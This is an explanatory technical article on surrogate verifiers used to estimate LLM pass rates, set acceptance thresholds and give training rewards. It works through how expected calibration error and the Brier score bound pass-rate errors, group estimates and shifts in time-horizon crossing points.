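# Surrogate verifiers for checking rewards: what calibration error says about estimated pass rates and thresholds

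## Surrogate verifiers, pass rates and calibration scores

A surrogate verifier is a program or trained model that judges whether an AI system's output is correct. It stands in for a trusted check, called the reference verifier, that takes too many resources to run every time. The reference verifier may be a program that checks formal proofs, a full suite of software tests or a human expert. It gives each response a verdict Y, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, which counts as the truth. The surrogate uses fewer resources and gives each response a score S, which is either a number between 0 and 1 or just 0 or 1.

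Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) use surrogate verifiers to estimate how often a model is right, to decide which of its answers to accept, and to reward it during training. A surrogate's mistakes affect all three uses. A common way to summarise these mistakes is a calibration score, usually the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. Whether a low score guarantees an accurate estimate or a safe decision depends on what the score averages.

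### Why developers use a surrogate

The most obvious reason to use a surrogate verifier is to save time and compute, since training needs a verdict on every response at every step. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a training method that relies on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, and caches results to avoid repeating proof checks. In its setup, a training step with known answers took about 100 seconds. A less demanding alternative to Lean, an LLM judge with 72 billion parameters, still added about 80 seconds per step when it checked one answer to each of 128 questions. Human experts are slower still. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the laborious step in AI-assisted mathematics, because models now produce papers much faster than people can referee them.

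Often a task has no reference verifier. Many tasks are hard to formalise, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out, and even in mathematics, formalising a proof can take more work than writing the informal version. A formal check also covers only the statement as written, which may not be what the writer meant. For software, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that good feedback needs tests with wide coverage, which are often unavailable, and that tests taken from real code repositories can be too specific or unrelated to the bug.

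*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift in training from deterministic checks in mathematics and code to LLM judges that score answers against weighted rubrics, in domains where ground truth is undefined. The paper measures how good a cheap judge is by comparing it with a frontier LLM, which it treats as the reference. Choosing a reference is therefore partly a choice about what to trust. A calibration figure measures agreement with the reference, so it won't show whether the reference is wrong.

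The same trade-off is harsher in robotics, because a real test requires a physical robot and takes time. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and found that a high score becomes weaker evidence about the task as verdicts take fewer resources, come earlier and become more frequent.

### Verdicts and scores

Rule-based checkers give 0 or 1. A typical one for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, normalises its format and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) separates these answer checkers from execution-based checkers, which run a program against tests or a proof through Lean, and from model-based verifiers, which are language models acting as judges. A checker can follow its rule perfectly and still be wrong. If it compares strings, it rejects a correct "0.5" when the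 key has "1/2". The same checker can be a reference or a surrogate, depending on its role. For example, a full test suite can serve as the reference for a quick run of a few tests.

Learned judges can give a graded score. The judge that Shum and colleagues trained reads the whole record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug, then predicts a single word, YES for fixed or NO for not fixed. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model assigns 0.6 to YES and 0.2 to NO, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Shum and colleagues trained the judge on attempts they had labelled by running tests, so it learned to predict test results without running anything. Neither the training nor the formula guarantees that 75% of the attempts with score 0.75 are successful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that a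 learned verifier's soundness is empirical, not guaranteed. It therefore has to be checked against reference verdicts. An audit label is a reference verdict obtained for a sampled response in order to check the surrogate.

### Estimating, deciding and rewarding

The pass rate is the share of responses that the reference verifier accepts, either overall or for one prompt that a model has answered many times. The average of the surrogate's scores is an estimate of this rate. The mean residual, which is the average of Y minus S, is exactly the signed error of that estimate. It is negative when the surrogate's scores are too high on average and positive when they are too low. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies a version of this that combines LLM verifiers with a limited number of human labels to estimate a model's accuracy.

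Sometimes a developer might want to know the difficulty at which a model's pass rate falls below some level, such as one half. This difficulty is called the crossing point. The surrogate provides an estimated curve of pass rate against difficulty, and the natural measure of its error is the uniform error, which is the largest gap between the estimated and true curves anywhere in the range.

Using a surrogate to accept or reject responses requires an acceptance threshold, the score above which a response is accepted without further checking. The false-accept rate is the share of incorrect responses that the surrogate accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Reducing one tends to increase the other, and the right balance depends on the use. OSVerify, a tool for checking mathematical proofs described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*,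 is meant to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false-reject rate under a small tolerance. A surrogate can also leave unclear cases undecided. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), responses arrive one after another, and the algorithm sends a response to the strong verifier more often when the weak verifier's score is ambiguous.

If the scores are trustworthy as probabilities, the threshold depends only on what is gained or lost by accepting a response. Rothblum and Yona (2022) make this argument for medical treatment in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, and it applies directly to verifiers. Suppose that accepting a correct response gains P, accepting an incorrect one loses L, and rejecting changes nothing. Accepting a response that is correct with probability p yields pP − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p exceeds L/(P + L). In their medical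 example, the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one, so the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. For a verifier, the harm from a wrong acceptance may well be larger than the benefit from a correct one. If it is six times as large, the threshold is 6/7, about 0.857.

Verifiers are used as rewards mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.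 If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing response gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If the verifier also wrongly accepts one of the six failures, the mean rises to 0.375, the two correct responses drop to +1.29, and the wrongly accepted one rises to the same value. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. A learned judge can give its graded score as the reward instead of a 0 or 1, in which case the size of the score matters as well as which side of a threshold it falls on.

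### Calibration and ECE, on 10,000 responses

A surrogate is calibrated if, among the responses with score s, a share s are correct. If c(s) is the probability that Y = 1 given S = s, calibration means that c(s) = s for every score the surrogate gives. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the same definition for image and text classifiers, with Y = 1 when the classifier named the right class. They found that the large networks of the time were much more confident than accurate, even as their accuracy improved.

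The following example uses an invented surrogate that gives only three different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short. It has scored 10,000 responses whose reference verdicts are known.

| Score | Responses | Correct | Share correct | Share minus score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 320 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.130 |

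The true pass rate is (320 + 800 + 3,400)/10,000 = 0.452. The mean score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.50. The mean residual is 0.452 − 0.50 = −0.048, so reporting the mean score as the pass rate overstates the true rate by 4.8 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the share of responses that are correct against the surrogate's score. A calibrated surrogate's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This surrogate's points, (0.1, 0.08), (0.5, 0.40) and (0.9, 0.85), are all below the diagonal, so its scores are too high at each point. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many responses have each score, so a large gap that affects very few responses looks as bad as one that affects half of them.

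ECE fixes this by weighting. Its population form, the one that refers to the whole source of responses and not to a particular sample, is

ECE = E|c(S) − S|,

the average absolute gap between the share correct and the score, where E stands for the average over responses. For the example it is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.008 + 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.048. The group at 0.5 has the largest gap but only half as many responses as the group at 0.9, and the two contribute equally. A related figure, the maximum calibration error, drops the weights and reports the worst gap, here 0.10.

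ECE and the mean residual have the same size in the example only because all three gaps have the same sign. If the middle group were 60% correct instead of 40%, its gap would change from −0.10 to +0.10. ECE would stay at 0.048, but the mean residual would shrink to −0.008 because gaps of opposite sign cancel when averaged.

Real surrogates rarely repeat a score exactly, so nobody can read c(s) off a finite sample. The standard workaround is to sort responses into M bins by score, often ten or so of equal width, and compute

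binned ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |aₘ − s̄ₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ of the n responses fall in bin m, aₘ is the share of them that are correct and s̄ₘ is their mean score. With ten bins each score in the example gets a bin to itself and the binned figure is again 0.048. In general it is only an estimate of the population ECE, and a biased one, as Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, stress. The usual citation for binned ECE is Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, from 2015, though the same three researchers had already defined it, with ten bins, in a preprint of January 2014, *Binary Classifier Calibration*.

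An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048 would be good for a learned judge of code. When Shum and colleagues trained their judge on 500 examples, its ECE was 0.481, about seven times as high as when they trained it on 100,000.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and verdict, E(S − Y)². It is 0 if the surrogate gives 1 to every correct response and 0 to every incorrect one, and 1 if it does the reverse. Unlike ECE, it needs no bins, because each response contributes its own squared error.

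In the group with score 0.1, 8% of responses are correct and have squared error 0.9² = 0.81, and the other 92% have 0.1² = 0.01, so the mean is 0.0648 + 0.0092 = 0.074. In the group with score 0.5, every response has squared error 0.25. In the group with score 0.9, the mean is 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.0085 + 0.1215 = 0.13. The Brier score is the average of these means, weighted by each group's share of responses, which is 0.4 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.0296 + 0.0500 + 0.0520 = 0.1316.

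The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their probabilities. He summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one used here.

A Brier score of 0.1316 mixes several things together. A surrogate can score badly because its numbers are off, because it cannot tell good responses from bad, or because the responses are a hard mixture to begin with. The standard way to separate these is due to Allan Murphy, who in 1973 wrote the score as

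Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) recounts that Frederick Sanders had earlier split the mean squared error into two parts. Murphy's version splits one of those parts again. Within a group of responses that has score s and share correct c, the mean squared error is (s − c)² + c(1 − c). The first term is the squared difference between the score and the share correct, and the second is the variance of the verdicts within the group. The average of (s − c)² over all responses is the reliability term. The variance of all verdicts is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall pass rate, and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages around ȳ. The average of c(1 − c) is therefore ȳ(1 − ȳ), the uncertainty, minus the average of (c − ȳ)², the resolution.

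For the example:

- Reliability is 0.4 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.00016 + 0.00200 + 0.00100 = 0.00316.
- Resolution is 0.4 × (0.08 − 0.452)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.452)² + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.452)² = 0.05535 + 0.00054 + 0.06336 = 0.1193, after rounding.
- Uncertainty is 0.452 × 0.548 = 0.2477.

Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the Brier score: 0.00316 − 0.1193 + 0.2477 = 0.1316. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad. It uses squared gaps, whereas ECE uses absolute ones. High resolution is good. Uncertainty depends only on the pass rate, so it would be the same for any surrogate on these responses.

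Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more practical reading of the three terms, as differences between Brier scores. Replacing each score with the share correct in its group changes 0.1 to 0.08, 0.5 to 0.40 and 0.9 to 0.85. This lowers the Brier score from 0.1316 to 0.1284, and the drop is the reliability term. Replacing every score with the overall pass rate, 0.452, raises the Brier score to 0.2477, which is the uncertainty term. The difference between 0.2477 and 0.1284 is the resolution term. A surrogate that gives every response the overall pass rate has an ECE of zero but cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Siegert also warns that when continuous scores are sorted into bins, the three terms computed from bin averages may not add up to the Brier score, because scores vary within a bin.

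Miscalibration thus accounts for only about 2% of the example's Brier score, but it can still change a decision. If a wrong acceptance loses six times what a right one gains, as before, the threshold is 0.857. Responses with a score of 0.9 are above it, but only 85% of them are correct, so accepting them yields an average of 0.85 − 6 × 0.15 = −0.05 units per response.

Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 accepts the same 4,000 responses. These include 600 of the 5,480 incorrect responses, a false-accept rate of 10.9%. The 6,000 rejected responses include 1,120 of the 4,520 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 24.8%. Suppose a developer keeps only these accept-or-reject verdicts and discards the scores. For a surrogate that gives only 0 or 1, ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of verdicts that disagree with the reference. Here that share is (600 + 1,120)/10,000 = 0.172, more than three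 times the ECE of the original scores. The estimated pass rate is now 0.40 against a true 0.452. This error of 5.2 percentage points is only slightly larger than the 4.8 points from averaging the scores, because most of the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel.

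## Proofs about pass rates: what ECE and the Brier score bound

In the example with 10,000 responses, averaging the surrogate's scores overstated the pass rate by 4.8 percentage points, and the ECE was 0.048. The error of a pass rate estimated this way is at most the ECE, which is at most the square root of the Brier score. These bounds hold for the average score over a whole set of responses, but they do not apply unchanged to the share of responses the surrogate accepts or to the pass rate on a single prompt.

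### From the pass-rate error to the Brier score

The true pass rate is E[Y] and the estimate is E[S]. Among responses with score s, the average of Y is c(s), so averaging c(S) over all responses gives E[Y]. The mean residual is therefore the average gap between the share correct and the score:

E[Y] − E[S] = E[c(S) − S].

Positive and negative gaps can cancel in this average. They cannot cancel once each gap has lost its sign, so

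|E[Y] − E[S]| ≤ E|c(S) − S| = ECE.

The ECE is the average of |c(S) − S|, the size of the gap, and the reliability term is the average of its square. The variance of the gap's size is therefore reliability − ECE². A variance is never negative, so ECE² ≤ reliability.

The Brier score is the reliability term plus the average of c(S)(1 − c(S)), which is the variance of the verdicts among responses with the same score. This is never negative either, so reliability ≤ Brier. Taking square roots and joining the steps gives

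|E[Y] − E[S]| ≤ ECE ≤ √reliability ≤ √Brier.

The proof assumes nothing about how the surrogate works. It only needs all four quantities to refer to the same responses.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Equal to the quantity above it when |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate error | 0.048 | |
| ECE | 0.048 | all gaps have the same sign |
| √reliability | 0.056 | all gaps have the same size |
| √Brier | 0.363 | the score determines the verdict |

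The example's gaps all have the same sign but differ in size, so √reliability is slightly higher than the ECE. The square root of the Brier score is much higher, at 0.363, because 0.1284 of the 0.1316 Brier score comes from correct and incorrect responses sharing the same score. This mixing does not bias the average. With an estimate of 0.50, a limit of 0.363 would allow a true pass rate anywhere from 0.137 to 0.863.

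The Brier score alone cannot limit pass-rate error more tightly than its square root does. Suppose a surrogate scores every response 0.9 and all of them are correct. Its Brier score is 0.01 and its pass-rate error is 0.1, exactly the square root. The Brier score guarantees an error of at most one percentage point only if it is 0.0001 or lower.

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, proved a longer chain of inequalities for classifiers with any number of classes, from the square root of the Brier score down to ECE, with several other calibration errors in between. Their Brier score sums squared errors over all classes, so for two classes it is twice the one used here. Their calibration error also doubles, and the constants cancel to give ECE ≤ √Brier.

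When gaps have opposite signs, ECE can be much larger than the pass-rate error. In *SignalCount*, Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that estimates how many of a customer's records meet a criterion written in plain language. A fast classifier stands in for an LLM judge, and a lookup table converts the classifier's scores into probabilities that the judge would give a positive verdict. They checked an early version of the table against 1.66 million logged verdicts. They report that the average probability was 9.0% and the share of positive verdicts was 8.9%, a difference of about 0.13 percentage points. The ECE was 0.0083, more than six times as large. The table's nonzero probabilities were mostly 0.02 to 0.04 too high, but it gave a probability of zero to 1.37 million records, 0.42% of which had positive verdicts, and this shortfall cancelled most of the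 excess.

A developer who only wants the overall pass rate therefore doesn't need the verifier to be calibrated. The average score only has to equal the share of responses that are correct. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, trace this property to Murphy and Epstein's 1967 term "unbiasedness in the large".

### Binned ECE, whatever the bins

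Developers compute ECE from bins, and binned ECE also bounds the pass-rate error on the sample where they compute it. For bin m, the sum of Y − S over its responses, divided by n, is (nₘ/n)(aₘ − s̄ₘ). Every response belongs to exactly one bin, so these terms add up to the sample's mean residual, whatever the bin widths. Binned ECE adds up the absolute values of the same terms, so it is at least as large as the absolute value of the mean residual.

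With a single bin, the two are equal. Splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE, and it can raise it if errors that cancelled within the bin end up in separate bins.

In the variant of the example where 60% of the middle group is correct, instead of 40%, the ECE is 0.048. With two bins, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for scores above, the lower bin has 1,520 correct responses where the scores predict 1,400, and the upper bin has 3,400 where the scores predict 3,600. The binned ECE is (120 + 200)/10,000 = 0.032. This understates the ECE but still bounds the pass-rate error, which is (200 − 120)/10,000 = 0.008.

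*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) includes a proof that this understatement is general. With unlimited data, the binned version of a score has a lower calibration error than the score itself. This is a problem for estimating the ECE, but not for bounding the pass-rate error.

Computing binned ECE requires the reference verdicts, which already give the sample's pass rate. The bound is therefore useful only if it carries over to other responses, and applying it to them adds sampling error and assumes that the source of responses has not changed.

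The same catch applies to recalibration, which means adjusting scores to fit known verdicts. Replacing each score with the share of cases judged correct in its bin makes the binned ECE zero on that sample, so the average score equals the sample's pass rate. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that every procedure that is perfectly calibrated on its own sample averages verdicts within bins. They also note that earlier results rule out exact calibration on new cases when the underlying distribution is unknown.

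### Averaging scores and counting acceptances

Many developers report the share of responses that the surrogate accepts, which is a different estimator from the average score. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, call the first "classify and count" and the second "probabilistic classify and count".

In the example, the true pass rate is 0.452 and the average score is 0.50. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 6,000 responses if a score of exactly 0.5 is enough, and 4,000 if the score must be higher. The pass rate estimated by counting accepted responses is therefore 0.6 or 0.4, depending only on how the developer treats ties.

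ECE does not bound the error of a pass rate estimated by counting the responses accepted at a threshold. Suppose a surrogate scores every response 0.6 and 60% of them are correct. Its ECE is zero and its average score equals the true pass rate. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts every response, so the counted pass rate is 1, an error of 0.4. If instead every score is 0.5, half the responses are correct, and ties count as accepted, the error reaches 0.5.

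The Brier score does bound the error of a pass rate found by counting scores above a cut at 0.5. If the cut gives a response the wrong verdict, the response's score is at least 0.5 from the true label, so its squared error is at least 0.25. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at most four times the Brier score, and the counted pass rate can be off by no more than that share. In the example this limit is 0.526, far above the actual errors of 0.148 and 0.052. When the Brier score is small, the limit is tighter than the one for averaging. With a Brier score of 0.01, a counted pass rate is off by at most 0.04, but an averaged one can be off by 0.1. For the surrogate that scores every correct response 0.9, counting gives the right pass rate even though averaging does not.

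Card and Smith compared the two estimators on news articles, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. They trained classifiers on labelled documents from one period and estimated the share of positive labels among later documents. In every setting, counting did worse on average than assuming that the share had stayed the same. Averaging also did worse than that assumption when they had only 500 labelled documents and tuned the classifier in the usual way, for classification performance.

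When Card and Smith chose the classifier's settings for good calibration, averaging had the lowest mean error on the news articles and the Amazon reviews. Those labels came from people reacting to a finished text, much as a reference verdict comes from the verifier judging a finished response. No method was clearly best on the Yelp reviews, where the label was the reviewer's city, or on the tweets, where it was the writer's mood. Card and Smith warn that all the methods can still make large errors in the worst cases.

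Counting can also be more accurate than averaging. In one comparison by Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues, counting the records that scored at least 0.35 had a median error of 21.6% of the true count, against 29.6% for averaging. However, they had fitted that threshold using other customers' known counts. The error was 157.5% with a threshold of 0.1 and 88.3% with 0.9. They chose averaging for the deployed system, partly because its uncertainty intervals contained the true count more often.

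### Verifiers that give only 0 or 1

When a surrogate outputs only 0 or 1, its average score equals the fraction of 1s it outputs. Its ECE and Brier score both equal the disagreement rate, which can be proved in a few lines.

The Brier score is the average of (S − Y)². If S and Y are both 0 or 1, this average is the rate at which they disagree, because (S − Y)² is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

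For ECE there are two groups of responses. Among accepted responses the score is 1 and the share correct is c(1), so the gap is 1 − c(1), the share of them that are incorrect. Among rejected responses the score is 0 and the gap is c(0), the share of them that are correct. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives

ECE = P(S = 1) × (1 − c(1)) + P(S = 0) × c(0) = P(S = 1, Y = 0) + P(S = 0, Y = 1).

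The two terms on the right are false accepts and false rejects, each as a share of all responses. Their sum is the disagreement rate, so all three figures are equal.

The pass-rate error uses the same two terms with a minus sign:

E[S] − E[Y] = P(S = 1, Y = 0) − P(S = 0, Y = 1).

If the example's surrogate accepts only scores above 0.5, this is 6.0% − 11.2% = −5.2 percentage points. A 0/1 verifier can thus misclassify many responses and still give the correct pass rate if its two kinds of mistake are equally common.

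That balance depends on the pass rate. If π is the true pass rate, the false accepts are (1 − π) times the false-accept rate and the false rejects are π times the false-reject rate. With the example's rates, 10.9% and 24.8%, they balance only when π is about 0.31. If the verifier has these same rates on a weaker model that is right 10% of the time and a stronger one that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 17% of the weaker model's responses and 69% of the stronger model's. The estimated pass rates then differ by 51 points, while the true ones differ by 80. Corrections that use a labelled sample can undo this shrinkage.

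### Pass rates for single prompts and groups

Developers often want pass rates for parts of a data set, such as one subject, difficulty level or prompt. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with the average reward for its own prompt. A low overall ECE does not guarantee that the estimated pass rate for any of these parts is accurate.

Suppose 90% of responses are correct in one group and 10% are correct in a second group of equal size, and the surrogate scores every response 0.5. Half of all responses are correct, so c(0.5) = 0.5 and the ECE is zero. But the estimated pass rate is 0.5 in each group, which is too low by 0.4 in the first and too high by 0.4 in the second. ECE pools all responses with the same score before taking absolute values, so errors of opposite sign in different groups cancel.

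The Brier score takes each response's squared error before any averaging, so nothing cancels. Let G be a group that makes up a share g of all responses. The group's mean residual, squared, is at most its average squared error. That average, multiplied by g, is the group's contribution to the Brier score, which cannot exceed the whole. Hence

|E[Y − S | G]| ≤ √(Brier/g).

In the two-group example, the Brier score is 0.25 and g is 0.5, so the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71, while the actual error is 0.4. The limit is too loose to be useful for small groups. If 1,000 prompts have equally many responses, each prompt has g = 0.001, and the Brier score would have to be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that every prompt's estimated pass rate is within 0.1 of the true rate.

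A weaker statement about most prompts is more practical. The average squared pass-rate error, with each prompt weighted by its number of responses, is at most the Brier score. Prompts with an error above e therefore account for at most a fraction Brier/e² of the responses. With a Brier score of 0.01, prompts with an error above 0.2 account for at most a quarter of the responses.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a related bound while studying whether risk scores are calibrated for groups defined by attributes such as race or gender. They replace the Brier score with the excess loss, which is the surrogate's loss minus that of the best predictor that uses the same features and the group. For squared error, their limit on a group's calibration gap is 2√(excess/g). If the responses in the two-group example contain no useful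 information beyond the group, the best predictor scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and has a Brier score of 0.09. The excess is then 0.16 and the limit is 1.13, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The theorem also covers other losses, but for squared error the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and removing it lowers the limit to 0.57.

Excess loss has the advantage of leaving out uncertainty that no predictor could remove. But when the reference is a proof checker, the text of the response determines the verdict, so the best predictor from the full text would make no mistakes and the excess loss would equal the Brier score.

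*SignalCount* shows that estimated group pass rates can be wrong even when ECE is low. Its deployed lookup table had an ECE of 0.0037 on customers whose data was not used to fit it, but its estimated counts added up to 15% more than the true counts. Each count is the number of records in one set that match one criterion, which is the group's pass rate multiplied by its size. The median estimate was 29.5% too high where the system estimated that 1% to 5% of records matched, and 6.0% too low where it estimated more than 20%. The table reflects the average relation between score and verdict across all criteria, so it raises estimates for rare criteria and lowers them for common ones. The total was too high partly because it gives the most weight to the largest sets of records, whereas each estimate contributed at most 1,000 records to the ECE.

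Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues conclude that developers must check calibration separately for each criterion. A surrogate verifier calibrated on a mixture of prompts may well have the same problem, overestimating pass rates on hard prompts and underestimating them on easy ones.

### Older results on confidence and disagreement

Estimating accuracy without labels is an older problem in machine learning. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated the accuracy of several classifiers whose answers had to obey logical constraints, such as a rule that two categories cannot both apply. They assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and that at least one is wrong when their answers break a constraint. On four data sets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

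Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same image classifier twice with different random seeds and measured how often the two copies disagreed on unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate. In one set of experiments, error averaged 33.6% and disagreement averaged 34.8%.

They explain this by calibration. If we train very many copies, and a share q of them put an image in class A while the rest put it in class B, two random copies disagree on that image with probability 2q(1 − q). If the collection is calibrated, a share q of such images really belong to A. A random copy gets those wrong with probability 1 − q and the others wrong with probability q, so its error rate on these images is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate.

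They also point out that averaging the confidence values is more direct. For a calibrated classifier, this average equals its accuracy. That follows from the inequality between pass-rate error and ECE when the ECE is zero and Y records whether the classifier's own answer was right. For imperfect calibration, they proved that disagreement and error differ by at most a calibration error summed over classes. In the experiments above, the difference was 0.012 and the bound was 0.044. When the copies shared their training data and starting point and differed only in the order of training, the difference was 0.033 and the bound was 0.101.

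The theorem holds for any classifier that gives probabilities, so it applies to an LLM judge that answers YES or NO at random with some probability for each response. If those probabilities are calibrated, two runs of the judge disagree as often as one run disagrees with the reference. The disagreement rate between runs then estimates the judge's error rate, not the pass rate. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a response never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong. Its implied probabilities are 0 and 1, which are calibrated only if it makes no mistakes.

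So both routes depend on calibration, which nobody can confirm without labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal (2022) reproduced the work in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when error estimates matter most.

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, tested average confidence as an estimate of accuracy, using four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 91 question-answering data sets. They note that the average error of this method is similar to ECE, except that each bin is a whole data set instead of a range of scores. This average error therefore measures group errors that ordinary ECE can miss. They also trained a second model to predict accuracy from the full distribution of confidence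 scores, using data sets with known accuracy. It beat every simpler method in 8 of 12 settings and on average did as well as checking 40 labelled examples per task. No method was reliable in every setting.

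## Proofs about thresholds: how a uniform error moves the estimate

Developers also use pass rates to find crossing points, such as the task length at which an agent's pass rate falls to one half. If the estimated curve stays within ε of the true one everywhere, the true pass rate at the estimated crossing point is within ε of one half. The estimated crossing point is therefore close to the true one when ε is small and the true curve is steep near the crossing. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because the error may still be large near the crossing.

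### How far a crossing point can move

Let p(x) be the true pass rate at difficulty x, and suppose it is continuous and strictly decreasing. Suppose also that the estimated curve is always within ε of p(x). Let x(c) be the difficulty at which p(x) = c, and let x̂ be a difficulty at which the estimated curve equals c.

At x̂ the estimate is c, so the true pass rate there is between c − ε and c + ε. Because the true pass rate falls as difficulty rises, this gives

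x(c + ε) ≤ x̂ ≤ x(c − ε).

Only the true curve has to be monotone. If the estimated curve crosses c several times, every crossing lies in the interval.

Now suppose that the true curve falls by at least m per unit of difficulty throughout the interval. Moving from x(c) to x̂ then changes the true pass rate by at least m × |x̂ − x(c)|. That change is at most ε, so

|x̂ − x(c)| ≤ ε/m.

The slope m has to be the smallest slope in the interval. The slope at the crossing can be much steeper, and using it can make the limit too small.

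If the surrogate errs in only one direction, the estimated crossing point also errs in only one direction. For example, if the estimated curve is never too low, the estimated crossing is at or beyond x(c), so the model looks at least as capable as it is.

### Time horizons on a logistic curve

The best-known crossing points in AI evaluation come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which fits a logistic curve of an agent's success against the logarithm of the time a human expert needs for each task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

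Let x be the task length in doublings, counted from the 50% horizon. The curve is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(bx)), where b is the slope parameter per doubling, and it crosses level c at x(c) = ln((1 − c)/c)/b. With b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the estimated 50% crossing lies between x(0.55) = −0.20 and x(0.45) = 0.20. A shift of 0.20 doublings changes the task length by a factor of 2^0.20, or 1.15. The same calculation for other levels gives:

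| Level | Largest shift towards shorter tasks | Largest shift towards longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 doublings (factor 1.15) | 0.20 doublings (factor 1.15) |
| 80% | 0.35 doublings (factor 1.27) | 0.29 doublings (factor 1.22) |
| 90% | 0.75 doublings (factor 1.68) | 0.46 doublings (factor 1.38) |
| 99% | no limit | 1.84 doublings (factor 3.59) |

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). At the 50% crossing the slope is 0.25, and dividing the error of 0.05 by it gives the right shift, 0.20. At the 90% crossing the slope is 0.09, and the same division gives 0.56, which is too small because the curve flattens between 90% and 95%. Using the slope at 95%, 0.0475, gives 1.05, which is a valid bound but larger than the exact shift of 0.75.

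At 99%, one side of the bound disappears because the true curve never reaches c + ε, which is above 1. An estimate that is 0.05 too low everywhere stays below 95% and has no 99% crossing. The same side disappears at any level within ε of 1, and the other side disappears at any level within ε of 0. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for a similar practical reason. Measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

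Real curves tend to be shallower than the one in the table. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon as 4^(−1/β), where β is the slope on a natural-log scale, so b = β ln 2. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so b is about 0.7. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, figures from METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, so b is about 0.4.

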